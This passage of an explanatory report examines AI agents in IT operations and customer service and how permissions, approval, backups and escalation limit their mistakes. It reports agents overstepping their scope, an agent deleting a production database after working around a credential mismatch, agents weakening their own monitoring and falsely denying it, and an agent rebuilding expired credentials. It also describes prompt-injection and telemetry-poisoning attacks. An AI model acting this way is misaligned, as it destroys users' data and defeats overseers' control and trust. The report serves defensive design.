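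The agents ran in isolated test systems and could act without confirmation. After each run, software compared the system with its earlier state. Ji and colleagues counted it as an overstep when the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using an overly broad command.

They tested three models in three agent programs, making five combinations.

| Agent program and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs where it acted | Asked the user |
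|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

In the study, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The second range is the study's best-known result, but the abstract wrongly gives it as a share of all runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat the error. The first range shows how often a request led to an overstep, and the second shows how little a company could trust an action the agent had taken.

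DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of correct, contained actions, at 36.8% of all runs, but also the highest rate of oversteps. A company that compared agents only by how many tasks they completed correctly would have chosen it despite those oversteps.

Naming the exact target reduced oversteps the most. Of the runs in which agents acted, 32.1% involved an overstep when the request named the exact target, compared with 91.4% when it described the target most vaguely. Clarity about the action mattered less, with oversteps rising from 49.1% with the clearest wording to 70.6% with the vaguest. Agents could often work out the action if they knew the target. When they didn't know the target, they tended to pick a plausible one and act on it without checking.

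Signs of danger in the request had almost no effect on whether agents acted or how safely they did so. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained, low-impact operation and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system. Of the actions they took, 42.4% were safe in the first case and 43.0% in the second. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will be more careful because a request mentions production.

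Ji and colleagues also recommend giving agents a dedicated tool for asking the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and they suspect that such a tool explains the difference. But the model overstepped in about a third of runs in each program. The extra questions in Codex mostly replaced correct actions and runs that ended with neither a question nor an action. A question is more useful than a silent stop, but this comparison gives no sign that the tool prevented wrong actions. The choice of model seems to matter more, since Claude Haiku 4.5 asked most often and overstepped least in both programs that ran it.

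How often agents exceeded the permitted scope also varied by type of task. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks, 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, and between 14.4% and 37.6% of runs on each of the other seven types. IT operations agents do much of their work on shared settings such as traffic rules and alerts, where one change can affect every service that depends on the setting.

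The rates don't predict how often a company will have an accident. The test systems were simplified, and a real workplace has approval steps and background knowledge that would clear up some of the vague requests. The tests also used only three models, two of them small. But stronger models also make changes they shouldn't. In 261 of the 439 Incident-Arena failures where Fu and colleagues had a detailed record of an off-limits change, the agent had changed a part of the system other than the faulty one.

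### Why agents overreach

One explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing a task when it should stop and ask, though the term describes the pattern more than it explains the cause. The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern well, because the agent should have stopped at the credential mismatch but looked for a way around it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The company said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

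Vague instructions explain some cases. Ji and colleagues count PocketOS as one, because the user meant the agent to work only in staging and the instruction did not enforce that limit. Their experiment changed only the wording of instructions, so it is good evidence that vagueness causes oversteps. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because agents still overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted on an exactly named target, and at PocketOS nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

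Training may encourage agents to guess. Ji and colleagues argue that if developers reward a model for completing tasks, they also favour models that act when they should hold back. Suppose a request to delete "the old branch" could refer to any of four branches. If training gives one point for deleting the right branch and nothing for any other outcome, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while asking earns nothing. If training also deducts a point for deleting the wrong branch, a guess loses half a point on average, and asking becomes the better choice.

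This would also explain why warnings about production made so little difference. If the reward for finishing is the same on a test system and a live one, it doesn't teach the model to be more careful on the live one. But Ji and colleagues didn't train any models, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong actions and one without, and compare how often each acts without authorisation.

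OpenAI has reported another cause. Its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training a model to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer. Forgetting could matter a great deal when an agent works on an outage for hours and reads thousands of lines of logs after a rule near the start of its instructions. Forgetting is less likely to explain Ji and colleagues' results, because the problem there was what the request left out.

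Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing aid company Starkey Hearing, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make a bad situation worse by acting on its own mistake. In the checkout example, an agent that wrongly blamed the database for the memory leak might restart it, take the resulting errors as further proof that the database was faulty, and then replace it.

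### What a "confession" is worth

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this as an admission "on the record", and Live Science took its headline from the reply, *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it in reply to a question from a man who had just lost his database. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and an apology with a list of broken rules fits that situation well, whatever led to the deletion. The agent could read the earlier conversation, but it had no record of the computation that produced its request to Railway.

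Part of the confession is also doubtful. The only rule it quotes about destructive actions forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Crane says both his own project rules and Cursor's built-in ones failed, but that rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting a storage volume, which isn't a git command. A sensible engineer would have seen that the rule's purpose still applied, but the agent drew that conclusion only when Crane asked.

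Agents can also falsely deny their actions. One of the two OpenAI agents told its user that it hadn't removed a safety monitor when it had. There is even less reason to trust an agent's account of its motives, which are much harder to check than its actions.

A confession can still suggest what to investigate. For example, the agent claimed that it never read Railway's documentation, which a log of its tool calls could confirm or refute. Anything it wrote before the deletion is better evidence of its reasons than what it wrote afterwards. An experiment like Ji and colleagues' is better still, because it changes one condition at a time and tests whether the agent behaves differently, without relying on the agent's explanation.

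### Text planted by outsiders

An agent can also take a harmful action because an outsider told it to. A language model receives the company's rules, the customer's message, help articles and the results of tool calls as one long text. Developers label the parts and train the model to prioritise the company's rules, but the model still has to distinguish instructions to follow from material to read. A well-built address form, by contrast, stores whatever the customer types as an address, even if the customer types an instruction.

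Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker writes text that the agent will treat as an instruction and puts it somewhere the agent will read it. This is easy in customer service, because the agent's job is to read messages from strangers, and the attacker needs no password. The text may arrive through a support form, an email or a ticket, and it may do nothing until an employee asks an agent to summarise the record days later. The employee may never have seen the text.

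IT operations agents are also exposed to material from outside the company, even though they mostly read its own records. A web server, for example, typically logs what visitors request, including requests that fail. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry, the logs and measurements these agents rely on, as a channel that an attacker can write to.

The security company Noma Security found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce and called it ForcedLeak. It had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, an attacker could have hidden instructions in a web form for sales enquiries and used the agent to steal sensitive customer data. A customer support form carries a similar risk if it saves a stranger's words in a record that an agent later reads.

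Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had put fixes in place by September 8, 2025, and that the flaw became public on September 25. Agentforce can now send its output only to web addresses on a trusted list. Salesforce also secured an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. The trusted list blocks stolen data from leaving, but it doesn't stop the agent from following planted instructions. For example, an instruction to change a record inside Salesforce wouldn't need an outside address.

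Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps engineers manage systems on Google's cloud, had a similar flaw. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports that an attacker could plant instructions in a company's logs, and the assistant would process them when a user asked it to analyse the logs. The attacker might then misuse the assistant's connections to other services or lead the user to a fake web page. Tenable, the security company that found the flaw, rated its severity as medium, and SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched it.

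Cloud Assist read the planted text only when a user asked about the logs. An agent that starts work in response to an alert and makes repairs gives an attacker more opportunities. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues demonstrated an attack on such agents in an experiment, described in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They sent a system requests that caused errors and put a false but plausible explanation of a fault in its telemetry. Agents that acted on the explanation compromised the systems they were supposed to repair. The method ran automatically and needed no prior knowledge of the target.

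False evidence can be harder to spot than a planted order. An operations agent should be suspicious of a log entry that tells it to delete a database, but an entry that appears to show why the checkout service is running out of memory is what it is looking for. If the agent accepts the false cause, it will carry out a harmful action as an ordinary repair, without disobeying its instructions.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Planted instructions from an existing collection of 935 attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attacks that passed off an outsider's text as trusted data succeeded 49.1% of the time, or 25.0% with one of the defences in place. In the refund case, such an attack might make part of a customer's email look like a note from the shop approving $600.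 Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that teaching a model to ignore outsiders' instructions doesn't teach it which data to trust.

Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. In their tests, it reliably blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its normal work. This works because telemetry has a regular structure and little of what outsiders write is needed to diagnose a fault. The method is hard to use in customer service because a complaint consists almost entirely of an outsider's own words, and removing them would leave the agent with no case to handle.

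### Why written rules fail in both cases

Crane concluded from the deletion that system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives an agent, are "advisory, not enforcing". A rule in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model considers it alongside the task and everything it has read since. The agent can still break the rule if its own plan for finishing the job conflicts with it, or if an outsider's email persuades it to.

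If the headphone shop's $100 refund limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can still refund $600 after badly misreading a case or acting on a note forged to look like it came from the shop. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the $600 refund fails whichever mistake the agent made. The payment system doesn't check whether an $80 refund is deserved, however, so the agent's judgement still matters below the limit.

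Railway responded by changing its software to delay deletions, and Salesforce changed its software to restrict where its agent can send data. Neither change relies on the agent interpreting a rule correctly or accurately reporting whether it followed one.

Clear instructions are still worth writing, because they make oversteps rarer. But on a production database a single overstep can be enough.

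## Permissions and approval before an action

Written rules can't reliably stop an agent, so a company has to build limits into the software around the agent. Before an action runs, that software can check whether the agent's account has access to the system concerned and whether a person must approve the action. The action runs only if the account has access and any required approval has been given.

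### Permission and approval in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's IT agent uses both permissions and approval. Each agent has its own account, and the company chooses which groups of resources that account can read or change. Those limits matter because, according to Microsoft, the agent can carry out any action available through Azure's command-line tool. If its account covers only the checkout service, it can't delete the customer database, whatever it has read or concluded. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that an agent gets only the access its task requires. PocketOS lost its database partly because the agent found a token with far more access than its task required.

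The agent's run mode determines whether it needs approval to act. Microsoft gives the example of a slow web application. In Review mode, the agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for someone to click Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft sets out how permissions and approval combine when the agent tries to change something.

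| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account has permission | The agent asks for approval, then acts | The agent acts at once |
| The account lacks permission | The agent asks for approval, then asks to use a person's permissions | The agent asks to use a person's permissions |

A person can therefore both approve an action and supply the permissions it needs. According to Microsoft, the action then runs with that person's permissions, which the system doesn't keep afterwards. This lets a company give the agent an account with few permissions for everyday work. But if an administrator with broad permissions approves an action carelessly, it can do more damage than the agent could with its own account.

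Only some employees can approve an agent's changes. Microsoft defines three roles. A Reader can look at the agent's work, a Standard User can also request changes, and an Administrator can approve them. Microsoft recommends the Standard User role for first responders and the Administrator role for managers and incident commanders. If the checkout service runs short of memory at 3:30 a.m., the on-call engineer may understand the fault but still have to wake a manager before the agent can roll back the release.

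Review is the default mode for the agent as a whole, and Microsoft recommends it for production incidents. But incident response plans, which set how the agent handles particular types of alert, default to Autonomous, and a plan's setting overrides the agent-level one. A company that creates a plan without changing its mode therefore gets Autonomous, even for production incidents. In March 2026, plans defaulted to Review and could not give the agent more autonomy than the agent-level setting allowed. Microsoft had changed both rules by June.

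In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email or post a message in Teams without approval unless the company adds a separate check.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

An agent needs passwords or tokens to use other systems, and it can misuse any that it can read. In an August 2026 essay, engineers at Microsoft describe an early test in which an agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a site that stores program code, expired. With no attacker involved, the agent tried to finish its task by reading its own source code, rebuilding the login procedure and asking a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use.

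Microsoft now keeps real credentials out of the isolated machine where the agent's tools run. A tool receives a stand-in code instead. When the tool sends a request, a separate program outside that machine checks the request and swaps the code for a real, short-lived credential. Each code works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If an agent found an old code in a file, as the PocketOS agent found a token, it couldn't use it.

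This doesn't keep every secret from the model, because a log or settings file may contain a password in plain text. In another incident, the agent found a customer's secret in stored code and copied it into its report and its saved memory, where it added a reminder to leave the secret alone. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, a Microsoft feature that gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task. The permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends, and the agent can't obtain authority that its user lacks. The agent can still make mistakes within the task, such as refunding the wrong customer while it has permission to issue refunds.

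### Sorting actions by possible harm

Most companies would want a stricter rule for deleting a database than for reading a log. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones run and sends everything else to a person. How the software treats an action depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage a mistake would do. The number of systems involved also matters, since restarting one server affects far fewer customers than restarting all of them.

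People who use agents already grant some permissions more readily than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners about permission requests from agents. Of those who answered, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23% would never allow deletion.

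The table applies this sorting to the headphone shop. The limits are illustrative and don't come from a real company.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order or a memory graph | No record changes, but private data may leak | Runs alone |
| Refund up to $100 | The shop loses a small sum | Runs alone, up to a daily total |
| Refund from $100 to $500 | The shop loses a larger sum | An employee approves |
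| Refund above $500 | The shop may lose thousands | The payment system refuses |
| Restart one of several checkout servers | The other servers take the orders for a minute | Runs alone |
| Restart all of them at once | Nobody can order for a minute | An engineer approves |
| Delete a database | The shop depends on its backups | An engineer approves, and deletion waits 48 hours |

A limit on the daily total is necessary because a limit on each refund doesn't limit the sum. An agent that wrongly refunds $90 to each of 1,000 customers costs the shop $90,000 without breaking the $100 limit per refund.

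A table like this sorts actions mainly by name, which Microsoft's engineers consider too crude because the risk also depends on the target and the evidence for acting. One of their agents had instructions to shut down virtual machines (computers simulated in software) only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut down the machines, and the same command might have been correct after all five checks.

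### Backups and delayed deletion

A company can also reduce the risk by replacing an action with one that is easier to undo. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* suggests having an agent disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. If the agent picks the wrong rule, someone can switch it back on.

Backups protect a database from an agent only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS kept some of its backups on the same volume as the live data. ClickHouse, a database company, instead gives each database on its managed service separate backup storage, with credentials that open only that database's backups. ClickHouse's *Copias de seguridad y restauración* describes a full copy every day and a log of changes archived at least once a minute. A customer can return the database to any moment in the past seven days and should lose about a minute of data at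 most. Railway, which hosted PocketOS, made this kind of recovery generally available for MySQL, a widely used database program, in October 2026, according to its *Changelog #0310* (2026).

If the shop restores its database to its 2 p.m. state, it also loses every genuine order that customers placed after that, and staff have to re-enter them. Recovery is also possible only if someone notices the mistake within the seven days.

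Delayed deletion avoids the need to restore data from a backup. The software marks the data for deletion but keeps it for a set period, such as the 48 hours that Railway allows. A period that short suits a live database, because customers notice within minutes that it is gone. A deleted archive might go unnoticed for months, so it needs a longer delay. Neither a delay nor a backup can undo a disclosure, such as an agent reading a customer's address to a stranger.

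### When approval is worth its cost

Approval prevents harm only when the action would have been harmful and the reviewer notices. It is worth its cost, on average, when

p × L × r > c

where p is the probability that the proposed action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review and the delay. The following numbers are invented.

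| | Restart one checkout server | Delete a database |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 2% | 1% |
| Loss if harmful | $200 | $500,000 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss that approval prevents | $2 | $2,500 |
| Cost of review and delay | $45 | $100 |

The restart isn't worth reviewing, because even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only $4, and the company would lose orders while the failing server waited. The deletion is worth reviewing, because a $100 review would prevent an average loss of $680 even if the reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful deletions. But the average loss without review is $5,000 per deletion, so the company would still lose an average of $4,320 even with the review.

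If delayed deletion reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to $2,000, the average loss falls to $20, and a $100 review costs more than it saves. A company that can undo an action cheaply needs fewer people to approve it. But the rule is based on averages, and a company that couldn't survive losing its database may reasonably pay for a review that costs more than the average loss.

The rule also treats each request separately, although one request can affect how carefully someone reads the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending 64% of a test set of agent actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through. Turan built this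 fatigue into the simulation, so the result can't show how quickly real people tire. But if they do tire this way, asking them to approve harmless restarts would make them more likely to miss a harmful deletion.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 50% catch rate in the example may be too high. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The check is a second AI model that reviews actions in place of the user (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*).

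Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Since most commands are probably safe, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and the dangerous command never ran.

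Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in letting it run without interruption. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Its data from real use also favor the automated check but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with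 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests in office tasks such as sending documents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The table includes only the groups that had to approve every action.

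| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

One likely reason for the difference is how often bad requests appeared. People who see one in every second or third prompt learn to look for them, while Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment. The studies also differ in what they count as bad. In Yan's study, 88% of the reviewers allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that action, reviewers caught about 68% of the bad ones.

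The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied directly to a refund desk or an operations team, because Anthropic's testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose. An engineer responsible for a live database may read more carefully, and a supervisor can understand "refund $400" more easily than a line of code. But a supervisor who approves 300 correct refunds a day could easily form the same habit. A company can measure its own catch rate by copying Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a fake bad request that never runs.

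Careful readers can also miss a problem if the approval prompt leaves out information they need. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem from the request. The researchers' improved prompt repeats the user's original restriction and states that the file contains the raw rows.

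Reviewers with this prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests, while those with a plain prompt approved 55%. A third group, who saw the same facts as a list of events in time order, approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts at all. The difference between 24% and 32.5% could be due to chance. Better prompts also had drawbacks. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and reviewers refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. A company should take both into account.

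*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. The shares who skim or approve by default may be higher in reality, since few people like to admit to carelessness.

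Approving a plan instead of each step might make people think harder. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But a rejection may mean only that the user prefers a different design, and people who do think about a plan can still be too easily persuaded. In another Anthropic experiment, 50 analysts worked with an agent that secretly favoured one of two reasonable options at each of four decisions. They chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Analysts who had already stated a different preference gave it up in 60% of cases.

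If an automated check only refers suspicious actions to a person, the person may still approve them. Another group in Yan's study saw only the actions that a model had picked out for review. The model picked out all seven that exceeded the user's request, and participants still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check has an advantage largely because it can block an action by itself. A third group in the study wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, approved most of the actions they were then asked about, and blocked only 40% of those that exceeded the request.

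### Approving each change or limiting the environment

The argument for having a person approve each consequential change is that an agent can take a wrong action without exceeding its access limits. The agent that shut down a virtual machine after three checks stayed within its permissions, but a person who saw that two checks were missing could have stopped it. Approval can also catch mistakes that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. AWS requires approval for every change its operations agent makes. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its automated check did far better than its testers.

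Microsoft's engineers argue that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident. They say that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system, but that if the person approves only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. They prefer an approach they sum up as "the environment is the policy", which limits what the agent's surroundings allow so that a forbidden action fails even if the agent attempts it.

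Both sides would require a person's approval to delete a database. They disagree about actions such as restarting a service or shutting down a machine, which can be routine or disastrous depending on the circumstances. For these, Microsoft is building an automated guard that scores the action, its target and the evidence, and sends only doubtful cases to a person. The guard isn't finished, and the engineers write that in production every change currently needs approval and the agent can't delete anything. These limits are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that its agent resolves up to half of incidents without a person, or with the Autonomous mode it offers customers, so the statements probably describe different systems.

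Limits on the environment have failed too. The engineers recently found that an agent could still perform a blocked action by using another tool. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Claude Code's automated check missed 12% of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. The evidence so far supports using automated guards rather than tired reviewers for frequent, low-stakes actions, but nobody has run an equivalent comparison on live IT systems or refunds.

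Microsoft's approach depends on irreversible actions being rare enough for people to review them properly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that they are. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents run by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 300 calls during an incident would need approval two or three times. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

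The 73% is a maximum, because Anthropic's model Claude labelled the calls and the researchers found that it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. The study covers a single AI company's customers, and the researchers couldn't always distinguish real work from tests. They also had each call judged separately, though a series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as with the auditor's file.

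The 0.8% figure may be a poor guide to customer service. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and customer service made up no more than a few per cent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. Almost every service case ends with a message, and many involve a payment, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would send nearly every case to an employee. A shop that wants its agent to work alone has to accept some irreversible mistakes and limit their size, as the $100 refund limit does.

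## Passing a case to a person

Suppose the agent refuses to refund the headphones, the customer objects, and an employee has to take over. Escalation is the decision to pass a case to a person, and the handover is the transfer of the case and the information that goes with it. An employee who takes over has to finish the job, whereas someone who approves a single action only says yes or no before the agent carries on.

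### What triggers an escalation

A customer, a written rule, the agent, a monitoring program or a supervisor can trigger an escalation. Each can miss a case that needs a person or escalate one that doesn't.

| Trigger | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | She gives up without asking | She only wants to know when live chat is open |
| A rule about the amount, topic or customer's vulnerability | She is in serious debt but uses none of the listed phrases | She mentions a hospital because she works in one |
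| The agent's own uncertainty | The agent is sure of a refund rule that is out of date | The agent doubts a refund that clearly qualifies |
| A monitoring program | She stays polite while the agent misunderstands her | She is angry with the courier but happy with the agent |
| A supervisor | The chat goes wrong while the supervisor is busy with another | The agent would have solved the problem alone |

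Even a request for a person, which seems the simplest trigger for a transfer, can be misidentified. Salesforce's help agent at first mistook questions about live chat for such requests. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that keeps track of requests for a person instead of relying on one keyword, and uses fixed code to decide whether to transfer the customer. Waiting for a second request avoids some mistaken transfers, but customers who wanted a person the first time have to ask again, even where the law gives them a right to reach one.

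NatWest, a British bank, has built an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A second language model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and if it finds any, directs the customer to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. In tests reported in *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), this second model caught more than 90% of the cases that needed a handover (recall), and more than 90% of its handovers were justified (precision).

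Precision could be much lower in live use if few customers need a handover. Suppose half the test cases needed one and the model scored exactly 90% on both measures. It would then have wrongly transferred 10% of the customers who didn't need one. If only 200 of 10,000 live customers needed a handover, the same model would correctly transfer 180 of them and wrongly transfer 980 others, so fewer than one in six handovers would be justified. Atreya and colleagues don't say what share of their test cases needed a handover.

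*SCOPE* (2026), a method for checking an agent's replies against written policies, counts three things as a handover: a live transfer, a ticket that a specialist will handle, or a promise that a person will get in touch. It doesn't count a phone number that the customer has to call herself, so NatWest's phone line might fail this check.

An agent can also escalate because it doubts its own answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, calculate when it should. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, W the cost of a wrong action and L the cost of an employee's time. Acting costs (1 − p) × W on average, so the agent should escalate when

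p < 1 − L / W

If a wrong decision costs the shop $20 and an employee's time costs $5, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, then asked whether it would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the prediction rule was 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91%. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change its employees' workload without changing its own rules.

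Without the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time when it had the accuracy figure. Without the figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A customer service agent rarely has such a figure, so estimating p is harder than applying the formula.

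An agent that is unsure about one detail may be able to ask an employee about it instead of handing over the whole case. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and agents, lets the agent ask a short multiple-choice question. In one example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. If nobody answers in time, the agent uses a default, which should be the less harmful option, such as leaving both orders open for now.

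### The Taobao experiment

The cost formula assumes that a person who takes over will get the case right. A field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, suggests that this depends on why and when the person takes over (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*).

Alibaba randomly divided 647 remote customer service workers into two groups. From August 15 to 31, 2024, 302 of them supervised an agent on standard problems and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. One monitoring program checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests the agent couldn't handle. When either raised an alarm, the supervising worker took over. Workers could also step in without an alarm.

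Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats were suitable for the agent. Wang and colleagues report that these chats became 16.8% shorter, while customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

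The workers' other chats improved slightly, becoming 1.8% shorter and rating 0.091 points higher, apparently because workers switched away to other customers less often. Pay may also have contributed, since workers' earnings depended on the quality of these chats but only on the number of the agent's chats they handled. These other chats made up 94% of the total, so the overall average rating did not change significantly.

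To see when takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the supervised chats with similar ones that people had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Escalation for emotion | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
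| A supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.524 |

The changes in chat length given here differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues read results on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages. The correct overall reduction is 15.5%, close to the published 16.8%, but the correct reduction for chats without a takeover is 48%, well below the published 64.6%.

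Two thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats in which no person took over. The total fall was about 0.45 points, weighting each group's fall by its share of chats. Many companies would count these chats without a takeover as resolved by the agent alone. The agent probably solved the problem about as often as a person would, since repeat contacts didn't rise. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the way the agent communicated.

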